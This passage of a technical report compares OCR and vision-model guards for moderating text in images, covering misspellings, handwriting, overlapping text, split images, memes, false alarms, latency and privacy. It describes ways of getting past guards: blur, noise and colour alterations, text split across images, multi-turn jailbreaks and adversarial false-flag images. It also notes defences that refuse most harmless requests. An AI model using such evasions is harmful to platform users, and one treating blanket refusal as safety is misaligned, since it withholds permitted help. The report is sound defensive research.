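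Image generators and people both misspell words. The audience usually understands the misspelled words anyway, and a checker has to as well. Lee and colleagues altered about 5% of the characters on otherwise clean pages and found that conventional OCR engines and vision models handle misspellings differently.

Tesseract made few mistakes on the altered words, and 77% of those were within two character edits of the text on the page. Vision models sometimes replaced a misspelled word with the correct one. These corrections accounted for 24% of GPT-5.4-mini's mistakes on scrambled words and 59% of those made by olmOCR, a specialised document reader. Gemini 3 Flash and the two conventional engines made no such corrections.

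Lee and colleagues describe these figures as shares of all scrambled words, but each row of their results adds up to 100% with no category for words read correctly, so the figures must be shares of the mistakes. Mistakes were rare. Qwen3.5-4B misread 3.0% of the scrambled words, and 27% of those misreadings were corrections, so it corrected fewer than one scrambled word in a hundred. The pages had small but sharp type, and corrections may be more common when the letters are unclear.

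Correcting misspellings often helps moderation, because a word list can match "bicycles" but not "bicycels". But operators can't count on the model to do it. In tests on reading single highlighted words, Qwen3-VL-4B corrected up to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more, the length of "bicycels". It is more dependable to transcribe the text as written and have a language model interpret the spelling. This also gives moderators who review an appeal a record of the original wording.

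Misspellings also made the vision models less accurate on the correctly spelled words around them. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.4% of words on clean pages and 2.9% of the correctly spelled words on pages that included scrambled words. Tesseract's error rate rose only from 0.4% to 0.6%.

### Handwriting

Large vision-language models now read handwriting better than conventional OCR does. *CHURRO* (2025) found that several of them beat OCR systems on both handwritten and printed historical pages. In *METATR* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that includes historical documents, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest character error rate on handwriting, at 28.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 31.2%. Microsoft's Azure service, which the benchmark treats as a traditional OCR pipeline, came second to Gemini on print (30.8% against 17.6%) but ranked lower on handwriting. Most of the open models, especially the smaller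 ones, did much worse on handwriting than on print.

Error rates near 30% partly reflect the material, since some of the pages are medieval and others run to thousands of words. Photographed notes are usually shorter and more modern. Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *OmniHandwritingOCR*, tested 13 models on modern handwriting, in both English and Chinese. These are the character error rates for some of them:

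| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General vision model | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General vision model | 16.4% | 11.9% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | Specialised reader | 19.4% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | General vision model | 20.1% | 43.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | General vision model | 26.1% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | Specialised reader | 39.8% | 76.1% |
| PaddleOCR-VL | Specialised reader | 47.5% | 32.5% |
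| MinerU2.5 | Specialised reader | 93.4% | 150.7% |

These rates are also higher than an operator would see on ordinary notes, because the researchers first ran Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the public samples and discarded those it read easily. Although this selection put that model at a particular disadvantage, it still had the lowest rate in both languages. Size and specialisation predicted performance poorly here. An eight-billion-parameter general model nearly matched one nine times as large, and every specialised reader did worse than both on English. The test did not include conventional OCR engines or human readers.

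The kind of transcription error matters as well as the number. Guo and colleagues kept the writers' own errors in the reference transcripts, so models that corrected them scored lower. Some models did correct them, inserted plausible words, or dropped symbols that were hard to read. In *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), the best of 17 models copied about 85% of the entries on handwritten maternity records exactly, but its hallucination rate was 6%. A conventional engine that fails on messy handwriting tends to return gibberish, often with a low confidence value. A vision model may instead return a fluent sentence that nobody wrote, which a text guard cannot distinguish from an accurate transcript.

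It is less clear how well people would have done. *WildHandBench* (2026) includes human baselines and presents its tasks as a challenge to people as well as models. The best of its 18 models scored 71.85% on a mix of handwritten text, tables and formulas. A useful test for moderating short notes would compare a guard with ordinary readers on the same photographs.

### Two messages in the same place

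The clearest measurement of a gap between people and models comes from *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026), which used 300 pictures, each with two harmless phrases on top of one another, one in fine lines and the other in soft shading. Ten people and six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read the pictures at two sizes. The table shows the share of phrases that readers copied out exactly. The models' figures are for a prompt that simply asked them to transcribe all the text.

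| Picture size | Phrase | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Fine lines | 99.7% | 80.3–98.7% |
| Large | Soft shading | 96.3% | 0% |
| Thumbnail | Fine lines | 0% | 0% |
| Thumbnail | Soft shading | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

People read both phrases in 96% of the large pictures. The models read the fine lines but missed the shading, though they read the same shading easily in the thumbnail, where the lines had disappeared. So the fine lines kept the models from reading letters they could otherwise recognise. On a social network, a vision guard that behaved like this would check only one of the two messages that users read.

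İncidelen and colleagues then told the models that each picture contained two phrases and explained how to look for the second. No model got more than 1% of the shaded phrases right. Several returned a second phrase anyway, but it was usually unrelated to the real one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite returned an average of 1.99 phrases per large picture with these instructions and 1.09 without them. An operator who tells a vision guard to search for concealed text may therefore end up moderating text that the guard invented.

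The pictures all used one style of overlap. The ten people had no limits on time or viewing distance, so they may have done better than someone scrolling past. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that watermarks, stamps and archival documents might cause similar problems.

### Simple changes and commercial services

Operators who buy a moderation service can't inspect how it reads an image, but they can test whether its decisions stay the same when the image is altered. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) ran this test in July 2026 with seven simple changes to blur, noise or colour, and counted how often a service flagged the original picture but passed the altered one.

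The comparison between services tested pictures but not words. OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Rekognition and Google's SafeSearch each received the same 1,000 images from a pornography dataset. Two of the three colour changes got at most 4.2% of flagged pictures past any service. The third got 44.0% of flagged pictures past Amazon's, 8.1% past OpenAI's and 6.3% past Google's. With added noise that left the pictures moderately similar to the originals, the shares reached 30% to 46%.

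Alecci and colleagues also tested images with text, but only on OpenAI's service. They chose 11,605 captioned pictures from Hateful Memes to test content that a service has to read, and submitted them without typing out the captions. The service flagged 1,337 of the originals, or 11.5%. The three colour changes each got between 13.6% and 21.5% of those flagged images through.

That interpretation is doubtful because OpenAI's service doesn't score hate or harassment in images, so the flags on the memes must have come from other categories. Alecci and colleagues removed unsupported categories from another of their datasets for this reason but kept the memes. They also measured the similarity of whole images without checking whether captions stayed legible. Their results show that the service's image scores are unstable but provide little evidence about whether it can read a caption.

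The findings still matter for typographic images that combine words with a violent or sexual picture. Running OCR alongside the image classifier may catch the words when the classifier misses an altered picture, but the study didn't test this. Alecci and colleagues recommend using these services as one layer among several, retesting them regularly with altered images, and sending uncertain cases to further checks or to people. For the retests, an operator could start by altering pictures its own moderators have already removed.

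### Reading the image at several sizes

One remedy is to have the checker read more than one version of each image. Enlarged strips help with small print. Judging by the overlapping messages, a reduced copy can also help, because shrinking the image removes fine detail that makes larger shapes harder for the model to recognize.

İncidelen and colleagues didn't test reading both sizes as a defence, but their figures give a lower bound on how well it would work. Gemini 3.6 Flash read 96.3% of the fine-line phrases in the large pictures and 100% of the shaded phrases in the thumbnails, so it would have recovered both phrases in at least 96.3% of the pictures, about as often as people did. For GPT-5.6 Luna, which read the fewest fine-line phrases, the lower bound is 78.3%, which is the 80.3% of fine-line phrases it read minus the 2% of thumbnails it misread.

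These results cover one style of picture at two sizes that happened to suit it. Small type is unreadable in a thumbnail, and neither size would make tilted, messy handwriting readable. Each extra reading also gives the checker another chance to flag a harmless image or report text that isn't there. If an operator uses several sizes, the guard should receive each transcript separately, because joining two partial readings could produce a sentence that appears nowhere in the picture.

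### Matching the checker to its audience

The other remedy is to use a reader at least as capable as the audience. For an assistant, the obvious choice is its own model or one with the same vision encoder. The checker will then fail on much the same images as the assistant, and those failures are mostly harmless because the assistant can't read the text either. A small OCR engine may miss text that a much stronger model can read, particularly handwriting.

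The checker should also receive the image at the size the assistant's model receives. In the experiment with overlapping messages, the same model read one phrase from the large picture and another from the thumbnail. If the checker gets the original file and the assistant gets a reduced copy, they may read different messages even if both use the same model.

A checker matched to the assistant may still miss requests that the assistant can act on. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, answered requests in images whose text it couldn't copy out accurately. An operator should therefore compare the checker's verdicts with what the assistant does, as well as comparing transcripts. The operator also has to redo the match whenever the assistant gets a new model, because the new model may read text that the old one couldn't.

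A social network can't match its checker to its audience in this way, because its audience is people. A model that misses the same text as an assistant would be a poor choice there, as the overlapping messages show. Combining different models may help, although the evidence is mixed. *CHURRO* found that combining Azure's OCR with Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no better transcripts than the two produced separately. Moderation is easier than transcription, however, because a guard can check both transcripts and needs only one of them to contain the harmful words.

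Some images will contain text that none of the platform's systems can read. A conventional OCR engine is useful here even when a vision model reads better, because the platform can use the engine's low confidence values to send such images to a person.

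## Does the meaning survive? Text split across images and words that depend on the picture

A checker can read every letter in an image correctly and still misjudge it. The message may be split across several images. The words may be harmful only when combined with the picture behind them, or their meaning may depend on who is speaking. More accurate OCR doesn't solve any of these problems.

### A notice in three pictures

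Suppose a tenant posts three pictures to the notice board in one message. The first shows the word "No", the second "bicycles in" and the third "the stairwell". The board displays them side by side, so neighbours read "No bicycles in the stairwell". The pipeline runs OCR on each picture and sends each transcript separately to the text guard, which looks for posts that state a rule. No transcript states a rule on its own, so the guard gives each a low score and the software publishes the post.

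Combining the three scores afterwards wouldn't help. Their maximum and average are both low because the rule exists only in the joined text. The software has to join the transcripts before the guard scores them. Joined in the order the board shows the pictures, they read "No bicycles in the stairwell", and the guard would hold the post as it held the typed version.

Gong and colleagues report that dividing text over several images defeated the OCR checks on deployed models.

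Split text can still be easy to read. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested how well Tesseract read 20 images whose text was split across three panels. The average character error rate was 11.5% at the original size and 16.2% after the images were shrunk to the size that one of the tested models receives. A guard built on a language model could probably still follow most of the text. If a pipeline can read all the parts and still passes the message, the more likely cause is that it didn't combine them.

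The measurement differs somewhat from the notice, because the panels were all in one image and each held its own question rather than a piece of a sentence. The researchers also cropped the panels before reading them, and an OCR engine may do worse if it first has to find the text in a crowded picture. Separate images need no cropping, so for them the missing link is, if anything, more likely to be the problem.

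### Joining the transcripts

The simplest remedy is to join all the transcripts in a message with any typed caption and send the combined text to the text guard. The software should join the transcripts in the order in which the audience sees the pictures. Trying every order would work less well, since three pictures have six possible orders and five have 120, and each additional order increases the risk of flagging a harmless post.

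Joining the transcripts of several images can also create sentences that nobody wrote. A tenant might post an album from a walk around the block, with a "No entry" sign, a "Bicycles" shop front and a "Stairwell" door plate. The joined transcript, "No entry Bicycles Stairwell", looks like a rule, so the guard should score the separate transcripts as well as the joined one. If only the joined text gets a high score, the software can send the pictures to a person or a vision guard instead of blocking the post.

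An operator also has to decide how far back to look. The tenant could post the three pictures as three separate messages, and a check that joins transcripts only within a message would process one fragment at a time. Joining the transcripts of a person's last few posts would catch this but also combine more unrelated text.

Operators can also split a message themselves when they cut a long screenshot into strips to fit a service's length limit. A sentence may begin in one strip and end in the next. Overlapping the strips keeps the line at each cut whole, but a paragraph that spans several strips is still split. The pipeline should therefore remove the repeated lines and join the strips' transcripts before classifying the text.

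Spotting suspicious images by their general look, without reading them, would take even less computation. Chen and colleagues tested this with two measures, the size of the compressed file and the variety of pixel values. When the file-size test caught 80% of the panels from attack images, it also flagged 67% of ordinary web images, which included photographs, fliers and memes. Using both measures together flagged 76% of the ordinary images at the same 80% catch rate.

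### Judging the whole conversation

With an AI assistant, the meaning may build up over several requests. A tenant could send the building's assistant a photo of the stairwell and ask for a poster based on it, then for a drawing of a bicycle in the middle, then for the words "Not here" underneath. Each request is harmless, and together they produce a house rule against leaving bicycles in the stairwell.

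Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLaVAShield* that checking single turns is badly suited to multi-turn conversations. People who want harmful help often start with innocent questions and spread their aim over text and images, and the assistant's earlier answers make later requests look like natural follow-ups. Their guard receives all the images, messages and answers so far. It rates the user and the assistant separately and gives a reason for each rating, so an operator can distinguish an assistant that refused a harmful request from one that complied.

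The team built 4,484 conversations to train and test the guard. An automated attacker, a vision-language model, produced the 756 unsafe ones by talking to two assistants. Another 2,000 were safe conversations from an existing collection, and 1,728 were altered copies. The safe and unsafe originals come from different sources, so a guard could learn to tell the sources apart. The altered copies partly correct for this weakness. In some, the team rewrote the assistant's unsafe answers as acceptable ones, and in others they removed the broken rule from the policy and relabelled the conversation as safe. The correction may not have been enough, since LLaVAShield flagged two in three harmless images in the comparison of guards published with *SingGuard*.

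An assistant may also fail to refuse harmful content that is split across images. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) reports that vision-language models seem to handle ordinary tasks with split images well, but that their refusals differ between a whole image and the same content in parts. The paper suggests that safety training may never have taught the models to combine weak signs of harm from several images when deciding whether to refuse. It therefore recommends training on both whole and split images. A guard built on a similar model would probably need the same training, because a model that accepts several images won't necessarily connect them.

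If an assistant connects the parts and answers, the operator may get one more chance to catch the request. The reply is typed text, and it may contain in one place what the user spread over three pictures.

### Which guards accept several images

Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision takes one image at a time. Its successor takes several, as do LLaVAShield and SingGuard. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the successor's model card, reports that most of the multi-image training examples had two to five images and that the tests mostly used three. It gives the new guard's results and the differences from the old one, which imply these figures:

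| Test | Guard | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 31% | 9% |
| One image | Llama Guard 4 | 41% | 9% |
| Several images | Llama Guard 3 Vision, given only the last image | 41% | 10% |
| Several images | Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 9% |

Llama Guard 4's gain of 20 points on several images may come only partly from connecting them. The old guard received only the last image and still reached two-thirds of the new one's recall, so much of the harm in this test was visible without the other images. The guards were also judging a model's answers, not users' requests, and an answer can be recognizably harmful whatever the pictures contain. Llama Guard 4 was also 10 points better on single images, where there was nothing to connect, so perhaps half of the gain comes from its being a better guard in general. Meta ran the test on its own data, and the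 new guard still missed 39% of the harmful answers.

Llama Guard 4 is also limited on a notice board because Meta did not design it to classify images alone. According to Meta's developer guide, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the guard judges the typed text and the image together, so three pictures posted without a caption fall outside its purpose. The guide also excludes pictures made by image generators, which rules out using the guard to check a generator's output.

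*SingGuard* accepts the broadest input of the three guards, taking any number of images along with the user's message, the assistant's answer and the earlier conversation. Its developers trained it on pairs in which the picture and the text are each harmless but unsafe together.

Neither Meta's tests nor SingGuard's pooled results show how often a guard catches one sentence split across several pictures. An operator can measure this with harmless material by splitting ordinary notices across two to five pictures and mixing them with albums whose combined text states no rule. The operator can then run the joined transcripts through a text guard, run the same pictures through a vision guard that takes several images, and compare how many notices each method catches and how many of the other albums it wrongly flags.

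### The same caption over another picture

Even a complete transcript can leave out what makes a post harmful. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz et al., 2020) illustrates this with the caption "love the way you smell today". The caption is a compliment over a picture of roses and an insult over a picture of a skunk, but OCR returns the same six words both times.

Researchers at Facebook built a collection of 10,000 memes around this problem. They started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States and filtered them down to about 46,000 candidate memes in English. Annotators then rebuilt the memes using licensed stock photographs that kept the original meaning, and different annotators rated the results.

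For each meme that the raters found hateful, the annotators tried to make the smallest change that would render it harmless. They either kept the caption and replaced the picture, as with the skunk and the roses, or kept the picture and replaced the caption. Kiela and colleagues call these harmless versions benign confounders. A model that has merely learned to associate certain words or certain kinds of picture with hate will get one member of each pair wrong. The test set has the following make-up:

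| Kind of meme | Share of test set |
|---|---|
| Hateful only through the combination of picture and caption | 40% |
| Hateful through the picture or the caption alone | 10% |
| Harmless because of a changed picture | 20% |
| Harmless because of a changed caption | 20% |
| Other harmless memes | 10% |

These shares limit how accurate a guard can be when it reads only the transcript. Suppose each meme with a changed picture has the same caption as one hateful meme in the test set. A text-only guard must give both memes the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. Even if it judged every other meme correctly, its accuracy could not exceed 80%. The memes with changed captions set the same limit for a classifier that receives only the picture.

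### Scores then and now

The classifiers of 2020 fell well short of that limit. On the test set, where guessing gives 50%, the accuracies were:

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Better of two image-only classifiers | 52.7% |
| Text-only classifier | 62.8% |
| Best classifier with image and text | 69.5% |
| People | 84.7% |

Newer guards do far better. If half the memes in SingGuard's comparison were hateful, as in the original test set, GuardReasoner-VL's F1 of 0.87 would correspond to an accuracy between 85% and 88.5%, depending on the mix of misses and false alarms. That would be about as accurate as the people in the 2020 study, or slightly more accurate.

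There are reasons to be cautious about the match between models and people. The memes have been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. The labels are also uncertain, because annotators agreed only moderately. Small test sets add more error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for example, tests vision-language models on 500 of the memes, half of them hateful. At 85% accuracy, chance alone could move a score on a set that size by about three points either way.

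An overall score also hides whether a guard uses both the picture and the words, because the guard could do well on the memes that are hateful through their words alone and badly on the pairs. Counting a pair as correct only when the guard flags the hateful version and passes the harmless one would measure this directly.

The collection also doesn't show how often a real platform needs the picture to recognize a hateful meme. Kiela and colleagues removed memes with slurs, because a slur is hateful whatever the picture. To make the test hard, they set the share of memes that are hateful only when text and picture are combined at 40%. They also found that when one part of a meme was hateful by itself, it was almost always the text. A transcript therefore probably catches a larger share of hateful memes in ordinary traffic than these tests suggest.

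Hateful Memes labels each meme only as hateful or not hateful, as *Beyond Hate* (2026) points out, although earlier research separated hateful from merely offensive content. Kiela and colleagues chose a single label because they found the boundary between the two unclear and decisions based on it harder to act on. An operator whose rules also forbid insults can't use a Hateful Memes score to judge how well a guard would enforce those rules.

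### What a description can put back

The picture often shows whom the words are about. "Get them out of the stairwell" is a complaint about clutter over a photo of two bicycles, but an attack over a photo of two tenants. Hate speech rules depend heavily on who the target is. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* defines an attack on people because of their religion or disability as hateful, but not an attack on a famous person for some other reason or on a group that commits hate crimes. A guard that receives only the transcript has to infer the target without the picture.

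One compromise is to add a written description of the picture to the transcript so that a text model can judge both. *SIA* (2025) applies this idea inside an assistant. The system captions the image, infers what the user wants from the caption and the typed request together, and then uses that intent to guide its answer. The method needs no extra training, and *SIA* reports better safety than earlier training-free methods on three collections of risky image-text pairs.

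The description has to mention the detail that changes the meaning. "Two people sitting on the steps" would settle the stairwell example, while "a staircase in a block of flats" would not. Breiteneder and colleagues warn that methods of this kind rely on good captions and may not handle subtler combinations. They also describe CapAlign, in which a language model asks a vision model specific questions about a meme instead of accepting a general caption. A question such as "Who or what is in the stairwell?" is more likely to bring out the relevant fact, but the language model has to generate it.

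Adding a description of the image is a modest change for a platform that already has a text guard, and a moderator can read the description later along with the transcript.

### Who said what

Extracting text from a chat screenshot can also lose track of who said what. Suppose a tenant posts a screenshot in which a neighbour writes, in a bubble on the left, "No bicycles in the stairwell from now on", and the tenant replies, in a bubble on the right, "Who decided that?" People can see that the tenant is questioning someone else's rule. Software that reads from top to bottom returns both sentences as one passage without marking the change of speaker, and the text guard may hold the post because it appears to state a rule.

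Messaging apps show who is speaking through the position and colour of each bubble. In a group chat, the app may print a person's name only once, above the first of several messages. If the pipeline cuts a long screenshot into strips, the later messages can end up in a strip without the name.

Replies that quote an earlier message cause another error. Suppose the neighbour asks "Shall we ban bicycles?" and then "Shall we paint the hall?", and the tenant quotes the second question and answers "Yes, please". The app shows the quoted question in a small box above the answer. In a plain transcript, the second question appears twice, and the answer could apply to either proposal or to both. Pictures of quotations can cause a similar error. The speaker's name is often in small type at the bottom, and if OCR misses it, someone else's statement looks like the poster's own.

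An OCR pipeline can recover part of this by using the engine's word boxes to group words into bubbles, tell left from right, and label each message before the guard receives it. This works best for a conversation between two people. In a group chat, everyone except the phone's owner may appear on the same side, so the pipeline also needs the names or colours.

A vision guard receives the layout, but the conversation tests described above don't show whether it can use the layout to tell who is speaking. LLaVAShield gets each conversation with the user's and the assistant's turns already labelled, and under Meta's guide, developers attach each image to the turn where it appeared. A screenshot has no such labels, so the guard would have to work out the speakers from the bubbles.

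An operator can test whether a guard tells speakers apart with pairs of invented chats that have the same words in the same order but the speakers' sides swapped. In the first chat the neighbour announces the rule and the tenant questions it, and in the second the tenant announces it. A guard for posts that state a rule should pass the first screenshot and flag the second. When people post screenshots of abuse they have received, a guard that can't tell the speakers apart may treat the victim as the author.

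## What reading every image costs: false alarms, delay and languages

Nearly all images in a moderation pipeline are harmless, and a check that reads the text in every image will wrongly flag some of them. It also uses computing time on each image, delays the post or answer, and may leave a written record of what people's pictures contained.

### A million images a day

Suppose a platform receives a million images a day and one in a thousand is harmful. Its check has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful images, but it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 9,990. Only about one flag in twelve is correct. A false-positive rate of 0.1% changes the balance:

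| False-positive rate | Harmful images caught | Harmless images flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Review time at 30 seconds per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 91 hours |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% | 16 hours |

At the lower rate, two people working eight-hour shifts can review a day's flags, compared with eleven or twelve at the higher rate. Better recall doesn't reduce that workload. Raising it from 90% to 99% catches 90 more harmful images but removes no false alarms.

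The same check's flags are correct much more often where harmful images are common. If one in ten user-reported images is harmful, ten out of eleven flags are correct even at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Whether a real guard achieves a 1% false-alarm rate depends on which harmless images it receives. *KidsNanny* tested its pipeline and several other systems on 11,685 pictures from a collection that leaves out people, and each system flagged about 1%. In the main test, the 371 harmless images came from a benchmark of sexual content, and the pipeline flagged 123 of them, or 33%. LlavaGuard's published precision and recall imply that it flagged 91, or 25%. Most platforms receive a mixture of easy and difficult images, so neither test predicts the rate an operator would see.

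An operator can often reduce false alarms by raising the guard's threshold, but only if the guard's scores vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from a small version of GuardReasoner-VL were practically 0 or 1. When its false-positive rate was limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives intermediate scores that match its accuracy fairly well, but Na reports no recall for it at that limit. ResponseGuard also flagged too many images. Its average precision was 81.7% on text benchmarks and 67.7% on benchmarks with images, while its recall fell only from 87.1% to 81.9%.

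In the August 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GuardReasoner-VL blocked 11 of the 100 ordinary harmless requests rendered as images, while Llama Guard 3 blocked one of the typed ones. At that 11% false-positive rate, the platform in the example would flag about 110,000 harmless images a day while catching fewer than 1,000 harmful ones.

These requests were questions for an AI assistant, not posts on a social network, and the samples are small. One flag in 100 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that a guard's false alarm rate is below 0.1%, an operator would need about 3,000 harmless images with no flags. Zhang and colleagues describe their alarming but harmless requests as a worst case that should never be used as an estimate of the rate in deployment.

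They also found that a defence can score well on safety by refusing nearly everything. Among the defences they tried on Google's Gemini models, the one with the best safety figures refused 74% to 100% of the matching harmless requests.

### Which harmless images suffer

False alarms are most common among images that share words or scenes with harmful ones. A news photograph of an attack shows the same blood and weapons as a picture that celebrates one. When a user posts a screenshot of abuse as evidence, the transcript of its text is the same whether the user wrote the abuse or received it. Counter-speech, in which people argue against hateful messages, often quotes them.

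Safety posters have to name the danger they warn about. A school's poster about threats may list examples of threatening messages, and a text guard may score those lines as harmful because it gives too little weight to the heading "Tell a teacher". Medical pages combine anatomical words with uncovered skin, so both the text check and the image check may flag them, as with the breast cancer post on Instagram.

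An average false-positive rate can hide how often the guard wrongly flags these users' images. Suppose 5,000 of the platform's million images are of these kinds, and the guard flags half of them. They make up 0.5% of the traffic but produce 2,500 of the 9,990 false alarms, about a quarter. A charity that posts evidence of abuse could lose half its images while the operator reports a false-positive rate of 1%.

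The guard comparisons above don't give separate results for these groups. An operator can measure the false-positive rate on a few hundred examples from each group and send flagged images of these kinds to a human reviewer instead of blocking them automatically. The reviewer needs the caption and the surrounding conversation, because the picture alone may not show why someone posted it.

Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless images in ways too small for people to notice and got four guard models to flag them in 78% to 84% of attempts.

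### How long a check takes

Most of the published timings come from people who built one of the systems. The KidsNanny team timed its own pipeline and two vision guards on an RTX 4090 graphics card. Na timed ResponseGuard and the small GuardReasoner-VL on an RTX A6000. The last column gives the calculated number of cards needed to process a million images a day if each card handled one image at a time without a pause.

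| System | How it works | Time per image | Cards needed | Timed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny | OCR and a text model, after an image classifier | 0.12 s | 1.4 | Its developers |
| ShieldGemma-2 | Vision guard | 1.14 s | 13 | KidsNanny's developers |
| LlavaGuard | Vision guard that writes a rationale | 4.14 s | 48 | KidsNanny's developers |
| ResponseGuard | Vision guard that returns only a score | 0.16 s | 1.8 | Na, its developer |
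| GuardReasoner-VL, small version | Vision guard that reasons in writing | 10.12 s | 117 | Na |

The OCR pipeline was about nine times as fast as ShieldGemma-2. ResponseGuard, which also processes the pixels, came close to the OCR pipeline's speed, but on a different GPU. Much of the difference in speed comes from generating text. GuardReasoner-VL generated about 238 tokens, one after another, before each verdict. ResponseGuard generates no text and calculates a probability in a single pass, which takes 67.6 milliseconds plus 88 milliseconds for an image.

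Written reasoning added little accuracy in Na's tests. ResponseGuard had a slightly higher F1 on harmful answers (0.773 against 0.766), while the reasoning guard did better on a set of harmful images (0.71 against 0.66). When Na had the reasoning guard write its reasons again, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images changed. Na did not separately test whether either guard could read text inside images, so an operator would still have to check that ResponseGuard, the faster of the two, can.

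Training can also shorten a guard's output. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) penalised unnecessary length, and their larger guard's average output fell from 280 tokens to 177 with no loss of accuracy. They report no timings.

General vision models that receive a written policy fall between these extremes. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that models that don't reason before answering usually took less than a second, even for posts with text and images. A more detailed policy added only a few hundred milliseconds for most models, while each extra image in a post slowed the check. Response times for models accessed through commercial APIs varied with network traffic and scheduling.

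OCR can also take a lot of computing power, because the newer document readers are themselves vision-language models. *LightOnOCR* (2026) compared seven configurations of such readers on one Nvidia H100, and speeds ranged from 0.88 pages a second for dots.ocr to 5.71 for its developers' own model. At those speeds, a million full pages a day would need about two to thirteen of those processors. A ten-word meme takes less work than a full page, so these figures are closer to what screening long screenshots would require.

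Speed also depends on how many images the processor handles at once. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) includes a comparison in which the model Falcon-OCR read 0.39 pages a second when given one page at a time and 1.95 when given eight. With eight, each page took about 4.1 seconds to finish instead of 2.6, but the operator paid a fifth as much per page. A platform can accept that delay for photo albums, but someone using an assistant has to wait for the check before any answer appears.

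On video, OCR can lose its speed advantage over vision models. *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding* (Yu, 2026) compared systems that look for fraudulent invitations in short Chinese finance videos. The existing pipeline read the text in one frame per second and passed the transcript to a text model, which took 1.7 to 2.6 minutes per video. A vision model with 32 billion parameters, given the video directly, took about 1.9 minutes, but its average recall across the four types of invitation was 36.7%, compared with 69.2% for the pipeline.

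Having the assistant check itself also adds to the cost of a request. Zhang and colleagues calculated this cost for ECSO, a method in which the assistant judges its first answer and, if it finds harm, describes the image in words and answers again from the description. ECSO takes up to four model calls and typically multiplied the cost of a request by 1.1 to 2.3. On two open models that received disguised requests, ECSO did not significantly reduce harmful answers when its checks received only what the user had sent.

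Checking the answer while the assistant writes it hides some of the delay. Na ran ResponseGuard after each sentence, and it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they were finished. At the same setting, it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, which few operators would accept.

### Scripts and languages

In a language that its tools handle badly, an OCR pipeline may read fewer images and also flag fewer of those it reads. Suppose it reads 95% of harmful images in English and flags 90% of those, which gives the 85.5% recall from the earlier example. In another language, it reads 80% and flags 60% of those, for a recall of 48%. If one harmful image in twenty is in the second language and the rest are in English, the platform's overall recall is still 83.6%, which hides the fact that people who speak the second language get about half the protection.

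A conventional OCR engine needs a recogniser trained on the script. Tesseract, for instance, loads separate data for each language or script, and without the right data it may return nothing, or Latin letters that resemble the shapes in the image. The accuracy of vision models also varies by language. In the handwriting test described earlier, GPT-4o's character error rate was more than twice as high in Chinese as in English, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B did better in Chinese. An operator therefore can't assume that the best tool for one language is the best for another.

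Even when the transcript is perfect, a guard may handle some languages poorly. GuardReasoner-Omni also checks speech, and its larger version had an F1 of 0.45 on MuTox, a multilingual collection, and at least 0.80 on the four other audio tests. The collections differ in more than language, and results for speech may not apply to text in images, but the gap is large enough that operators should ask for results by language.

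Translating everything into one language lets an operator write each rule once, but translation can change the meaning of a key word. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a language model that rewrote English requests in classical Chinese turned a pesticide into a sunshade, and the assistant answered about parasols. Slang and insults are especially prone to this, because a literal translation of an insult may be harmless.

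Confusing one language with another also causes false alarms. "Gift" is the German word for poison, so a German word list might flag a photograph of an English gift shop. Typed posts often come with a language setting, but a sign in a picture may be in any language, and two or three words give software little to identify it by. An operator that covers many languages needs to measure recall and false positives in each one, and send images with scripts its tools don't support to people who can read them.

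### What happens to the transcripts

People who send a screenshot of a private chat may not expect the service to extract its text. Once OCR has done this, staff can search the text, other systems can analyse it, and a thief can take millions of conversations in a small file. The text may name people who never used the service, such as the other person in the chat. The extracted text may also remain after the user deletes the picture, unless the operator deletes the text too.

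An operator may want to keep some transcripts because they help moderators handle appeals. If the platform in the example kept all of them, it would store 365 million a year. If it kept only the transcripts of flagged images, it would store 10,890 a day, of which 9,990 would come from harmless pictures. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would store 1,899 a day. Reducing false alarms therefore also reduces the number of innocent people whose private words are stored in a moderation log.

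A vision guard that explains its verdict may quote or summarise the image, and the explanation then needs the same protection as a transcript. Sending images to an outside service creates another copy, whichever design the operator uses.

It is safest to keep the transcript in memory only until the guard has scored it, and to save it only if the image goes to review. For saved transcripts, the operator can set an early deletion date, record who opens them and forbid other uses such as advertising. Software can also remove names and numbers before saving, but it can miss those that OCR garbled. *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models* (2025) describes tests on a similar task, finding patients' details printed into medical images. A multimodal model did slightly better on partly hidden text, while a dedicated OCR model did as well or slightly better on clear text, with up to 70% less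 delay.

### Running two checks on every image

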